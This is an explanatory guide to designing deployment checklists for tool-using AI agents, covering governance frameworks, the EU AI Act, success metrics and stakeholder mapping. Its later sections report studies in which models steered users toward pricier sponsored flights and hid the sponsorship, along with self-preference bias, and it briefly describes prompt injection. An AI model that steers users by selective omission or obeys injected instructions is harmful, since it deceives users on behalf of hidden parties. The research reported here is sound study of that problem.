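# Deployment design checklists for AI agents that use tools and influence decisions

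## What AI agents are and what a deployment checklist is for

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools. A tool is any function, database, service or other agent that the agent can call to read information or change something. A chatbot that answers questions from its training alone is not an agent, but it becomes one if it can search a company registry, read the results and search again if they are not useful. A deployment checklist is a written specification that a team completes before it deploys an agent. It records whom the agent serves, what it may do, what information it may rely on, who can stop it and how people will find and correct its mistakes.

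There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats being an agent as a matter of degree, based on how hard the system's goals are, how complex its environment is, how well it adapts to the unexpected and how much it does without supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of commercial agents by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), adds no definition of its own and uses entry criteria, such as the ability to make at least three tool calls without help. A team unsure whether its product counts as an agent can instead ask what the software can access or change and how much it decides for itself.

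### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the most usable breakdown of an agent's components. The model is the central component, which interprets the task and produces each next step. Instructions are the standing text that gives the model its role and limits. Memory stores information from earlier in the job or from previous jobs. In planning, the model divides a goal into steps, which it may revise as results come in. Tools connect the agent to files, databases, payment systems and other agents, often through a common format for requests between agents and tools, such as the Model Context Protocol.

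Controls constrain the agent's other parts. Access controls set what the agent can see or change, guardrails are software checks that screen its behaviour, and approval rules make it wait for a person. Logging records what the agent did. IMDA added controls and logging to its list of core parts only in version 1.5, in May 2026. A team can forget them because an agent works without either.

Each part can fail in its own way. A plan can miss the user's intent. Even with a good plan, the agent can call the wrong tool or give a tool the wrong input. Hidden instructions in a web page or document can redirect an agent that reads them, an attack known as prompt injection. Several agents may also work together, in sequence or under a supervising agent. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) treats them as one system for permission purposes, because agents that each behave acceptably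 can break the rules in combination.

### Action space and autonomy

An agent's action space is the set of actions that its tools and permissions allow. Its autonomy is how far it decides its own steps without a person's involvement. IMDA shows that the two vary separately by placing a software-engineering agent at four positions:

| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees the list of files but needs approval to open any of them; cannot write files or reach the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step, along a fixed procedure, or both |
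| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases features and fixes by itself |

An agent's action space depends on which systems it can reach (a sealed test environment, the organisation's own systems, outside services) and whether it can write to them or only read. An agent that operates a computer through its screen and keyboard has an unusually large action space, since it can do nearly anything a person at that machine could do. Autonomy depends on whether the instructions prescribe a procedure or leave the plan to the model, and on how often a person must approve the agent's actions. Oversight ranges from a person approving every action to the agent finishing the job and someone possibly auditing it later.

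An agent's autonomy depends more on how it is deployed than on which product it is. Staufer and colleagues found that autonomy can vary widely within a single product. In ordinary chat, the user directs every turn, while a "deep research" mode in the same application works largely alone. On business platforms, a person configures triggers and limits by hand, after which an incoming email can start the agent and it runs with nobody involved. A deploying team can't determine from a vendor's general description which of these it has bought, so it has to record its own setup.

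*The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers who build agents for end users, found that the developers' safety controls often reduced the autonomy and adaptability that made their products agents. Agency adds risk, and developers lower that risk by removing some of the agency. Whoever fills in a deployment checklist is making the same trade-off, and the checklist can at least help them make it deliberately.

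### Who is involved

A developer builds the model or the agent. A deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use and is responsible for how it is used. A user gives the agent a task. An affected party is anyone for whom the agent's output has consequences, whether or not they use the agent. One company can hold several of these roles, and documents define the roles differently. For example, the "system deployer" described by Shavit and colleagues also builds the software around the model, so it is partly a developer as defined here.

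Shavit and colleagues illustrated why the roles matter with a shopping assistant. A user who does not live in Japan asks it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have built a more reliable model, the system deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have chosen not to let the assistant make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues concluded that at least one person or legal entity must be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. A deployment checklist records who is accountable before any harm occurs.

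### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a private bank uses an AI agent to check where prospective clients' money came from. For each file, the agent reads the client's documents, picks out the people, companies and sums in them, searches company registries, compares the registry entries with the documents, and drafts a memo. A compliance officer uses the memo to decide whether to accept the client. The agent handles 1,000 files a month. The four officers have a combined 480 hours a month for review, or just under 29 minutes a file if they review every one.

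The bank is the deployer and the officer is the user. The client is an affected party, and so are the relatives and business partners named in the file. The action space is small, since the agent reads, searches and drafts one memo, and cannot open an account or write to the client. It has more autonomy than this small action space suggests, because it chooses which names to look up and what to include in the memo.

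Such an agent needs careful specification even though it only advises, because the officer bases the decision on what the memo contains. If the agent confuses the client with a namesake, or leaves out the company that explains the fortune, an honest client may lose the account even though every human involved follows procedure. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) make the general point in *AI-GRACE* that a recommendation can have serious effects even when the agent executes nothing. Presenting information is the lowest level on their five-level scale of permitted independence and recommending is the next, and the agent needs an authorised scope at both. The World Economic Forum likewise counts an output as a "consequential event" if it has significant legal, financial or reputational impact, whether or not the agent has carried out a transaction.

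The contrary view has some merit when the reviewer redoes the work, because an officer who pulls every registry entry again can treat the memo as a convenience. At 29 minutes per file, officers will probably do this rarely, so the memo's sources and omissions need their own rules.

### Why testing the model does not settle it

Cuneo and colleagues point out that the same language model can be used in a read-only assistant or in an agent with authority to change operational records, and that evaluating the model alone cannot justify either deployment. Suppose the model sometimes misreads a company number. Its published test results are the same in both deployments, but the assistant would only display the wrong number, while the agent would overwrite a client's record with it and pass the error to any system that reads the record next.

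Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, doubt that any amount of general performance could validate a particular deployment. Part of their argument is that errors compound across steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.9 and four steps must all succeed, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. For the bank's five steps, the same rate gives 0.59. Even 0.99 per step gives only about 0.95, or about 49 flawed files in every 1,000. Benthall and Clark offer this calculation as an intuition, and it is no more than that, because it assumes that errors are independent and that no later step corrects an earlier one. An agent that checks its own work can do better than the calculation predicts, and one that makes mistakes in the handover between steps can do worse. Finding the actual success rate requires testing the whole chain in conditions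 as close as possible to the real ones, as Shavit and colleagues also concluded in 2023.

The rest of the argument is about missing information. The model was not trained on the private setting where a firm will use it. The application's designer does not control when an outside supplier updates the model, so a test result from March may not hold in June. The principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent is supposed to act, gets only general assurances from that supplier. Parts of the paper rest on doubts from 2025 about whether language models can reason, and newer models have made those doubts largely outdated. The argument about information still holds, because a supplier's tests of a stronger model still cover none of the bank's clients or rules. Model tests do have one clear use, which is to let a team rule out a model that misreads simple documents before building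 anything around it.

Institution-wide compliance leaves a similar gap. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) criticizes general risk frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, because they can establish that a bank has roles, policies and controls for AI but don't assess any particular agent. A deployment checklist works at the level in between, on one agent with a given set of tools in a given workflow.

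### How little developers disclose

A deployer could still ask the agent's developer for evidence about the agent itself, but for most agents the developer has published none. The first edition of the catalogue mentioned above, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), covered 67 systems. The second covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, with 45 fields of information on each. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of these agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Of the 240 safety fields across the 30 agents, 135 were empty.

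Developers of highly autonomous agents were not much more open about safety than other developers. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page lists 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer attributes this to many developers focusing on the underlying language model and disclosing little or nothing about the safety of the agents they build on it.

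These figures cover only what firms have published, and a firm may test thoroughly without publishing the results. The researchers worked from public information, ran no tests of their own and got substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They also excluded agents built for a single profession and agents that companies keep for internal use, so the invented bank's agent would not have appeared. Whether a firm skipped the tests or just didn't publish them matters less to a deployer, because it cannot base a decision on results it has not seen. It can require the results in the contract or run the tests itself. Staufer and colleagues note that when a customer builds an agent on another company's platform, the platform's owner cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the model.

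### The published frameworks

Several groups have proposed ways of writing all this down. OpenAI's 2023 white paper is now mainly of historical interest, though its seven practices recur in most later lists:

1. Evaluate whether the agent suits the task.
2. Constrain its actions and require approval for some of them.
3. Set sensible default behaviour.
4. Keep its activity legible to the user.
5. Monitor it automatically.
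6. Make its actions attributable to someone.
7. Keep the ability to interrupt it.

Shavit and colleagues presented these as a first outline with many open questions, and warned that none of them covered protecting an agent from attackers who try to hijack it.

Benthall and Clark published their argument in October 2025. They include a five-step design process but report no trial of it. Both work at Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, so they have an interest in concluding that the value lies in validation.

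The IMDA framework has the most official standing of the group. The agency issued it in January 2026 and updated it to version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is non-binding guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether built or bought. Companies contributed the case studies, so these are more useful as illustrations than as evidence. The World Economic Forum published its playbook in the same month with the consultancy Capgemini, based on workshops and interviews with practitioners. The playbook's main form is a seven-section authorisation record for each deployment.

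Two research papers followed. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, July 2026) draws on requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with stating what a system has to do. It proposes one document to justify having an agent at all and another to set its terms. Arora and colleagues argue that without these documents, teams bury the decisions in prompts, tool definitions and runtime settings. Two senior practitioners helped shape the documents, and validation on real systems is still to come. *AI-GRACE*, from September 2026, is the newest. It works from an organisation's aims and legal duties down to technical controls, with a fictional retail bank as its example. Cuneo and colleagues say it has no empirical validation yet.

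### The EU AI Act

Unlike these frameworks, the EU AI Act is law. It bans some uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on a high-risk class, requires transparency in certain others (such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI) and leaves most of the rest alone. The European Commission describes the high-risk class as uses that can pose serious risks, including to health and safety. A system can fall into this class if it is, or performs a safety function in, a product covered by the Act's Annex I, such as a medical device, which EU safety law already regulates. It can also do so if it is meant for a use listed in Annex III. The National Law Review's summary of those uses includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Classification depends on the intended purpose, so being an agent does not by itself make a system high-risk. The duties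 for Annex III systems were to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had fallen behind. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Other parts already apply. The first bans took effect in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, and the transparency rules on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for some systems already on the market. A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. The invented bank's agent, as described, does not assess anyone's credit, so the credit assessment entry in Annex III does not cover it. If the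 bank began to use the memos in decisions about lending to individuals, the agent's purpose would change and the bank would have to classify it again.

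## Deciding whether an agent is needed and what its users need

Before a team decides what an agent may do, it should establish that the job needs one. Arora and colleagues describe a recurring failure they call "unjustified agency", in which a team builds an agent where conventional software, a fixed workflow or a prompted language model would have been enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps and calls the model at some of them, from agents, in which the model chooses the next step. It recommends starting with a workflow, because workflows are cheaper and easier to test, and moving to an agent only if the task requires it.

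### The Agency Justification Record

Arora and colleagues turn that advice into a document, the Agency Justification Record. The team completes it before choosing an architecture and keeps it, so that whoever maintains the software later can see why it has the autonomy it has. A task is a strong candidate for an agent if it meets most of six criteria. Arora and colleagues apply them to two hypothetical cases:

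| Criterion | Hospital discharge agent | Code review agent |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended steps: nobody can reliably fix their number or order beforehand | Yes: the work is full of exceptions | No: the checks are mostly known |
| Unstructured context: success depends on interpreting ordinary language or ambiguous material | Yes: clinical notes, insurers' letters, unclear histories | No: code changes are structured and the rules explicit |
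| Actions across systems: the agent must inspect, update or coordinate outside systems | Yes: health records and insurers' systems | No: read-only access to code changes |
| Checkable progress: someone can spot a bad course before it does harm | Yes: reconciled medication lists, clinicians' sign-off | Yes: accuracy of the comments |
| Bounded risk: the team can specify limits on harm before deployment | Yes: nothing is final until a clinician approves it | Yes: a developer checks each comment before it appears |
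| Measurable advantage over a baseline | Yes: at least a 20% reduction over 90 patient episodes | No: little projected gain in turnaround |

The hospital agent prepares patients to leave an acute ward. A coordinating agent divides the work among three others. One compares hospital records with pharmacy records, one deals with insurers and books appointments, and one drafts the patient's instructions. If their results conflict, the coordinating agent hands the case to clinical staff. The code review agent would read proposed changes to a company's software, apply style rules and post comments. It meets only two of the six criteria, so Arora and colleagues reject it in favour of a prompted model in a simpler pipeline. The record of the rejected proposal stays on file, and anyone who later proposes an agent for the same job has to respond to it.

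Any of four conditions rules out an agent, however many criteria the task meets: a fixed workflow already performs adequately, nobody can verify the outcomes, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the design uses several agents because that looks neat and not because it has performed better. The condition on high-stakes actions makes sense only for actions that the agent can complete without a person's approval. Otherwise it would exclude the hospital agent, since a wrong medication list can injure a patient. The hospital agent passes because it may not sign discharge orders or send instructions to patients, but the hospital still depends on its clinicians to catch the agent's mistakes.

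"Most" of six criteria could mean four or five, and Arora and colleagues give no weights. The World Economic Forum's quicker test is whether the team can define success without specifying every step. By this test, a complicated job with a known procedure suits ordinary automation. Trial runs can also show how much the steps vary. In *AMLBench* (2026), which tests agents on real cases of blockchain money laundering, GPT-6 Astra needed five rounds of work for one case and 48 for another. It would be hard to write one fixed sequence for that range. But some of the variation may come from the agent taking unnecessary steps, so a team should read the runs as well as count the steps.

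### Fixing the threshold in advance

For the sixth criterion, the team commits to a measure, a threshold and a way of checking, because nobody can show that an agent beats its baseline before the agent exists. Arora and colleagues argue that without this commitment, no result could count against the decision to build an agent. Suppose the hospital's agent cuts discharge delays by 8%. If the team wrote down a threshold of 20%, the agent has failed. Without a written threshold, people who have spent a year on the project could call 8% a success, or find some other measure that happened to improve.

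The threshold also has to be high enough that meeting it justifies using an agent. The World Economic Forum recommends documenting the expected benefit before committing to deployment, so that the organisation can weigh it against the resources needed to govern the agent. A 2% improvement may be real but too small to justify the approvals, logs and reviews that an agent requires.

The hospital example has two weaknesses. Its baseline is the existing manual process, so even a 20% improvement would not show that the hospital needed an agent, because a fixed workflow might have achieved the same. Cuneo and colleagues ask for a credible alternative, such as conventional automation or a service that people deliver, and a careful team would compare its agent with both. The sample of 90 episodes is also small for counting medication errors, which the example covers as well as delays. If one discharge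 in ten contained an error, the old process would produce about nine errors in 90 episodes and a 20% improvement would leave about seven, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Turning needs into requirements

A threshold is only useful if it applies to something the users need. To find out what they need, a team can ask who uses the output, for which decision, by when, in what form, and which error would harm them most. The World Economic Forum advises involving end users and subject experts from the start, partly because the experts know the edge cases and can describe acceptable performance. *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a design study on agents for scientists who analyse complex data, adds the easily skipped step of checking what kind of tool the users expect before recommending an agent.

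The answers matter in a real system similar to the invented bank's agent. Bank of Singapore (2025) introduced an agent that drafts reports on the source of clients' wealth from financial statements, tax notices, property valuations and similar documents. Relationship managers, the bankers who deal with the clients, upload the documents and refine the draft, and internal review teams then assess it. The managers decide whether the report is ready to submit, while the reviewers judge whether its explanation of the wealth is sound. A fluent, complete-looking draft helps the managers, but it could make the reviewers' work harder if it hides a gap in the explanation.

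A stated need usually has to be made more specific before anyone can build or test it. An officer might ask for "a clear summary of the business background". When asked about past files, the officer may explain that they mainly want to know whether the client really owned the company whose sale explains the fortune. The team can then write a requirement that a tester can check against a file: for each major source of wealth, the memo gives the ownership dates in the client's documents, the dates in the registry and any disagreement between them.

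What users ask for, what improves their decisions and what the deployer can easily measure often differ. At Bank of Singapore, a relationship manager welcomed no longer having to spend days sifting through emails and documents. That is a reasonable thing to want, but the time saved is little evidence that the bank accepts the right clients. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes circular on risk-proportionate source of wealth establishment* (2026) summarises guidance that bears more directly on that decision. In the circular, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, advises banks to concentrate on corroborating wealth that is material or higher-risk, avoid trying to corroborate every item, and consider whether the information they already have is enough. An agent that collected everything it could find would look thorough but would go against this advice.

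Time is the easiest thing to measure, and the banks mostly publish figures about it. Bank of Singapore reported that its agent cut report-writing from ten days to one hour and substantially improved accuracy, but it gave a figure only for the time. Its parent company, OCBC (2026), announced a broader due diligence platform that can open accounts in 15 business days, compared with an industry median of about six weeks, but gave no error rate. Reuters reported that roughly 50 clients had been fully onboarded through the platform, which is a small sample for estimating the rate of rare, serious errors.

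Speed matters because honest clients suffer from delay and the regulator wants the industry to reduce it, but making speed the only target is dangerous. As a design step, Benthall and Clark recommend assuming that the agent achieves every stated objective and then looking for perverse results. An agent whose only objective was to open accounts within 15 days could achieve it by raising fewer doubts, so the bank also needs to measure accuracy. Low (2026), in *Private-bank onboarding time still a sticking point despite Singapore's push for speed*, reported that complex source-of-wealth checks can take months and straightforward ones much less. The bank should therefore compare the agent's speed with a baseline from similarly complex files, since an agent that received mostly simple files would seem to beat a baseline drawn from all of them.

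### Cost per correctly resolved case

The number of cases handled is a poor measure of success because bad work can increase it. A better measure is the total cost of all cases, including failed attempts and corrections, divided by the number resolved correctly. Cuneo and colleagues use a similar measure for their fictional banking assistant and do not count pending payments, unresolved conversations or repeat calls to correct errors as successes. The team also has to define "correctly". *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) counts a task as resolved only if it passes every checkpoint, which suits work where one wrong name can spoil an otherwise good memo.

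Failed runs can be expensive even before anyone corrects them. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), an experiment on one software task, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens (the units of text that models process and suppliers charge for), compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. Cost per success is the cost per task divided by the success rate. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), one agent cost $0.52 per task and succeeded on 76.67% of tasks, or about $0.68 per success. The cheapest configuration cost about $0.16 per success but succeeded on only 65.67% of tasks.

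The cheapest configuration might be a sensible choice for coding if automatic tests catch its failures and the team can try again. In compliance work, however, a wrong memo may look exactly like a right one. Dividing total time or cost by the number of correct cases barely penalises such errors when they are rare. Suppose officers spend 460 hours on 1,000 files, including corrections, and 20 wrong decisions slip through. The time is 27.6 minutes per file handled and 28.2 minutes per correctly resolved file. If the officers halved their checking and let 40 wrong decisions through, the time per correctly resolved file would fall greatly. This measure therefore needs a separate limit on serious errors. Cuneo and colleagues set one by requiring that resolution quality not fall, cost per resolved request not rise, and every critical test case have the expected outcome.

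### Whether validation matters more than the model

Benthall and Clark recommend that a team put more effort into this kind of specification and testing than into finding the most powerful model. A supplier's general assurances do not cover a particular organisation, so the application's designer has to turn that organisation's goals into measures and tests. Once good tests exist, the team can compare a large language model with any other method that passes them. A smaller model, a system of written rules or an optimisation method may do so faster, more cheaply and in a way that people can inspect. Some of the tests can also take over part of the work. For example, code that checks the sums in a memo could do the addition in the first place.

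Recent tests support the claim that a model's general ability does not establish its fitness for a particular use. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) tested five models on a specialised business programming language that is scarce in public training data. The best model solved 25.0% of tasks within three attempts, and none could write a working agent definition from scratch. Size and price were poor predictors of success. Letting the model compile and correct its code roughly doubled partial-credit accuracy. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test on scanned financial records, the best agent succeeded in 64.8% of its attempts. Agents usually solved a task in all three attempts or in none, so a bank could not rely on repeating a run to reveal a mistake.

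Experiments in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) also support the claim about simpler software, at least for repetitive work. The researchers recorded an agent's successful runs on everyday tasks such as moving an alarm. A second agent converted the recordings into workflows made mostly of ordinary code, which called a model only for a few narrow choices. On 30 new instances, the workflows succeeded every time and the original agent succeeded 29 times. The workflows were also 98 times cheaper per run and repaid the cost of building them after 31 to 50 runs. The new instances had different data but used forms of request that the recordings already contained. When the second agent had only one recording, two of the three workflows failed on most instances because it had mistaken the details of one request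 for the general procedure.

In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept a model in charge but used a small one and tailored its instructions, tools and checks to each of seven business tasks. The best small model reached about 89% of the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 4% of the cost. In controlled tests, average accuracy fell from 89.1% to 68.0% as the cases became more varied. This fits Arora and colleagues' first criterion, since the reason for using a capable agent is stronger when the steps differ more between cases.

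Apart from its outdated doubts about reasoning, the argument's weakest point is its prediction of what would replace large models. Benthall and Clark expected skilled use of older techniques, such as linear programming, to take over much of the work. In these experiments, Yang and colleagues instead used a large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to tailor the tools and instructions of the small models that replaced large ones. They got worse results when a cheaper model did the tailoring, and stronger small models gained more from it. General ability still matters, but a team may need a more capable model to build the software than to run it.

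For the invented bank, cost is a weak reason to replace the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost an average of $1.74 per task in Yang and colleagues' tests. At that price, 1,000 files a month would cost about $1,740, which is small compared with the cost of 480 hours of officers' time. Predictability is a better reason, because ordinary code can compare a date in a document with a date in a registry the same way every time. The bank can keep the model for reading documents and following chains of ownership.

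### The invented bank's entries

The bank's agent meets most of the six criteria, but the case for open-ended steps is only moderate. Its five steps come in a fixed order, and only the registry search varies, because one holding company may lead to another. The bank therefore compares the agent with a fixed pipeline as well as with its present process. The figures below are invented. A material error is one that could change the officer's decision. If the officers use all 480 hours, they must resolve at least 960 of the 1,000 files correctly to stay within the limit of 30 minutes per correctly resolved file.

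| Checklist line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Give an accurate account of where a prospective client's money came from and what remains unexplained, so that an officer can accept or refuse the client. |
| Users | Four compliance officers. They need the memo within two working days of receiving complete documents, with unresolved questions at the top. The costliest error for them is a missing person or company, because nothing in the memo would prompt them to look for it. |
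| Baseline | Memos that relationship managers write by hand, with material errors in 6%, and a fixed pipeline that uses the same model and searches each name once, with material errors in 5%. |
| Success threshold | Material errors in no more than 3% of memos, for simple and complex files separately, and no more than 30 minutes of officers' time per correctly resolved file, including corrections. If the agent misses either limit, the bank uses the fixed pipeline. |

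## Mapping stakeholders and finding hidden principals

The officers who read the memos are only some of the people with a stake in them. Before a team states any objectives, Benthall and Clark want it to identify the stakeholders, their roles, and what each of them wants. They also want the team to establish which stakeholders are the principals, whom the system should benefit most, and who uses the system. The team's description should also cover the resources the system can draw on, such as databases or the open internet, and the options and constraints the setting imposes.

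A team can usually answer the questions about users and resources from its own plans. Incentives and principals are harder, because colleagues may disagree about whose side the agent should take. The answers fit in a table, which is more useful if it also records how far each party can influence the agent, what its errors could do to them and how they could object. For the invented bank, it might look like this:

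| Party | Interest | Influence on the agent | Exposure to its errors | Means of objecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Quick and fair acceptance, privacy | Supplies the documents | Delay or refusal | Can question a refusal, but may not learn the reason |
| Relatives and business partners named in the file | Accuracy, privacy | None | False statements about them in the bank's records | Almost none, since they do not know the memo exists |
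| People who share a client's name | Not being confused with the client | None | The same | None in practice |
| Compliance officers | Sound decisions in the time available | Can return a memo | Responsibility for a bad decision | Head of compliance |
| Relationship managers | Winning and keeping clients | Choose which documents to upload, and when | Lost clients | Senior management |
| Senior management | Revenue, no scandals | Sets targets, budget and instructions | Fines, lost business | Can stop the agent |
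| Victims of the crimes behind laundered money | Banks refusing the money | None, except through regulators | Criminals keep the proceeds | Police, courts |
| Model developer and tool suppliers | Sales, usage, data | Training, updates, search results | Loss of the contract | Contract terms |

The people with the least influence over the system are often badly exposed to its errors. A client's former business partner never uses the system, and a right to contest what the memo says about them is little use if they never learn that the memo exists. The bank can't count on complaints to reveal errors, so it has to make someone on its staff responsible for these people's interests.

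The table also goes out of date. Benthall and Clark ask whether stakeholders will change their behaviour once the system is running. At the bank, relationship managers could learn which documents lead to memos with no open questions, and stop uploading the others. They would then have much more influence over the agent than they did when the team filled in the table.

### Where Article 27 applies

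Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to do part of this mapping in a fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement applies to public bodies, and to private organisations that provide public services, when they deploy high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance.

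Before first using the system, the deployer must describe the process in which it will use it, how long and how often it will do so, which categories of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if that harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It must then report the results to the national supervisory authority. The assessment is one of the duties for Annex III systems, which become compulsory on 2 December 2027.

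The invented bank is a private company and its agent does not assess credit, so Article 27 does not apply. The article's list of what an assessment must contain is still a useful starting point for any team, but it does not cover the incentives of the companies that built or supplied the system. A deployer could complete the assessment properly and never discover that a supplier was paid to influence the agent's results.

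### How other parties' interests enter an agent

A hidden principal is a party whose interests shape what the agent does without the user being told. These interests can enter through the model's training, the provider's standing instructions, the platform the agent runs on, the suppliers of its tools, paid placement in its search results, or the deployer's own targets. These are ordinary business arrangements, but an attacker can also plant instructions in something the agent reads, which is a security failure.

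A deployer cannot inspect the model's training, though researchers have measured some of its effects. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the basic task, models went through a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, writing one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. A model with no preference would favour its own name on 50% of the items. In OpenAI's web application, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini on 98%. Through the programming interface, where it had no instructions stating its identity, the figure was 53%. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%. One line of standing instructions, which the provider usually writes, was enough to create the preference and set its direction. The researchers also found the bias when models evaluated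 job candidates and AI technologies.

The effect looks much smaller when models rank products, a task closer to choosing a supplier than pairing words with names is. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products. The models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justified. With text, models may not favour their own vendor at all. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment and found no sign that models preferred writing from their own vendor's models. Instead, they favoured model-written text in general. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. (The author discloses that he or she runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe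 brands.) If the same preference affects how models read clients' documents, a client whose adviser used a chatbot to explain the fortune could get a more favourable memo than one who wrote the explanation unaided.

Models also favour some outside sources over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) found that these preferences can outweigh content and persist when the prompt tells the model to avoid them. Most of these preferences are probably unplanned, and calling a publisher a hidden principal because it happens to benefit from what a model learned in training would stretch the term. But the harm to the user can be the same as with a hidden principal, and the same test can reveal it.

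### Sponsored recommendations

Platforms can influence an agent more directly. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user has no reason to complain, because the item is within budget and they never learn of the lower price.

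Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models handle this kind of conflict. They had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants for an owner who earned commission from certain airlines. The standing instructions encouraged but did not require the model to favour those airlines. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model could choose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much as the other. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the result.

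Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time on average to users whose messages suggested a well-paid occupation, compared with 48.6% for disadvantaged users. In a follow-up that varied the commission between 1% and 20%, the models responded less consistently to the commission than to the user's finances, so a deployer should not assume that a small referral fee is harmless.

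In another experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and when they did, they didn't disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights' price, duration or stops. A reviewer who checked each sentence for accuracy would have passed these answers, because the models steered users by what they selected and left out. Omissions are also the most harmful errors for the invented bank's officers.

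The experiment's instructions named the sponsors, so the rates measure how models resolve a conflict they are given, not how often they favour a seller unprompted. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently. But the basic result held when *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and two of OpenAI's older ones, with 100 trials each. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%.

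Maier and colleagues also found that the rates fell to 1.0% and 0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, presumably because recommending the more expensive flight is harder once the model has written both prices side by side. Telling a model whose interests to serve is less reliable. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Deployers would do better to require a fixed output format that displays the alternatives than to add an instruction about loyalty to the prompt.

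### Tools and paid placement

Even if the model and platform are neutral, the agent depends on what its tools return. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 openly accessible Model Context Protocol tool servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. Of these, 226 returned advertisements in response to the researchers' queries.

Advertising is rare among these tools, but it is poorly labelled. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 64.9% of their links hid the destination. On about half of the 226 servers, the tool's operator had inserted the advertisements itself, without an advertising network. This makes the problem hard to fix centrally, because a labelling rule adopted only by networks would miss these operators. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard field that marks each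 paid item, so that the user's software can display the label whatever the model writes. Their count is a lower bound because they could not examine tools that require a login, as many business tools do.

Providers can also compete to have the agent pick their tools. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) measures how providers' descriptions of their tools shift a model's choice between them, and warns that providers could tune the wording to capture traffic. According to *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), earlier research found that agents choosing between tools with the same function show biases linked to the provider and to the tool's position in the list. A deployer can remove this influence by specifying the tool for each step, which takes little work when the job needs only a few tools.

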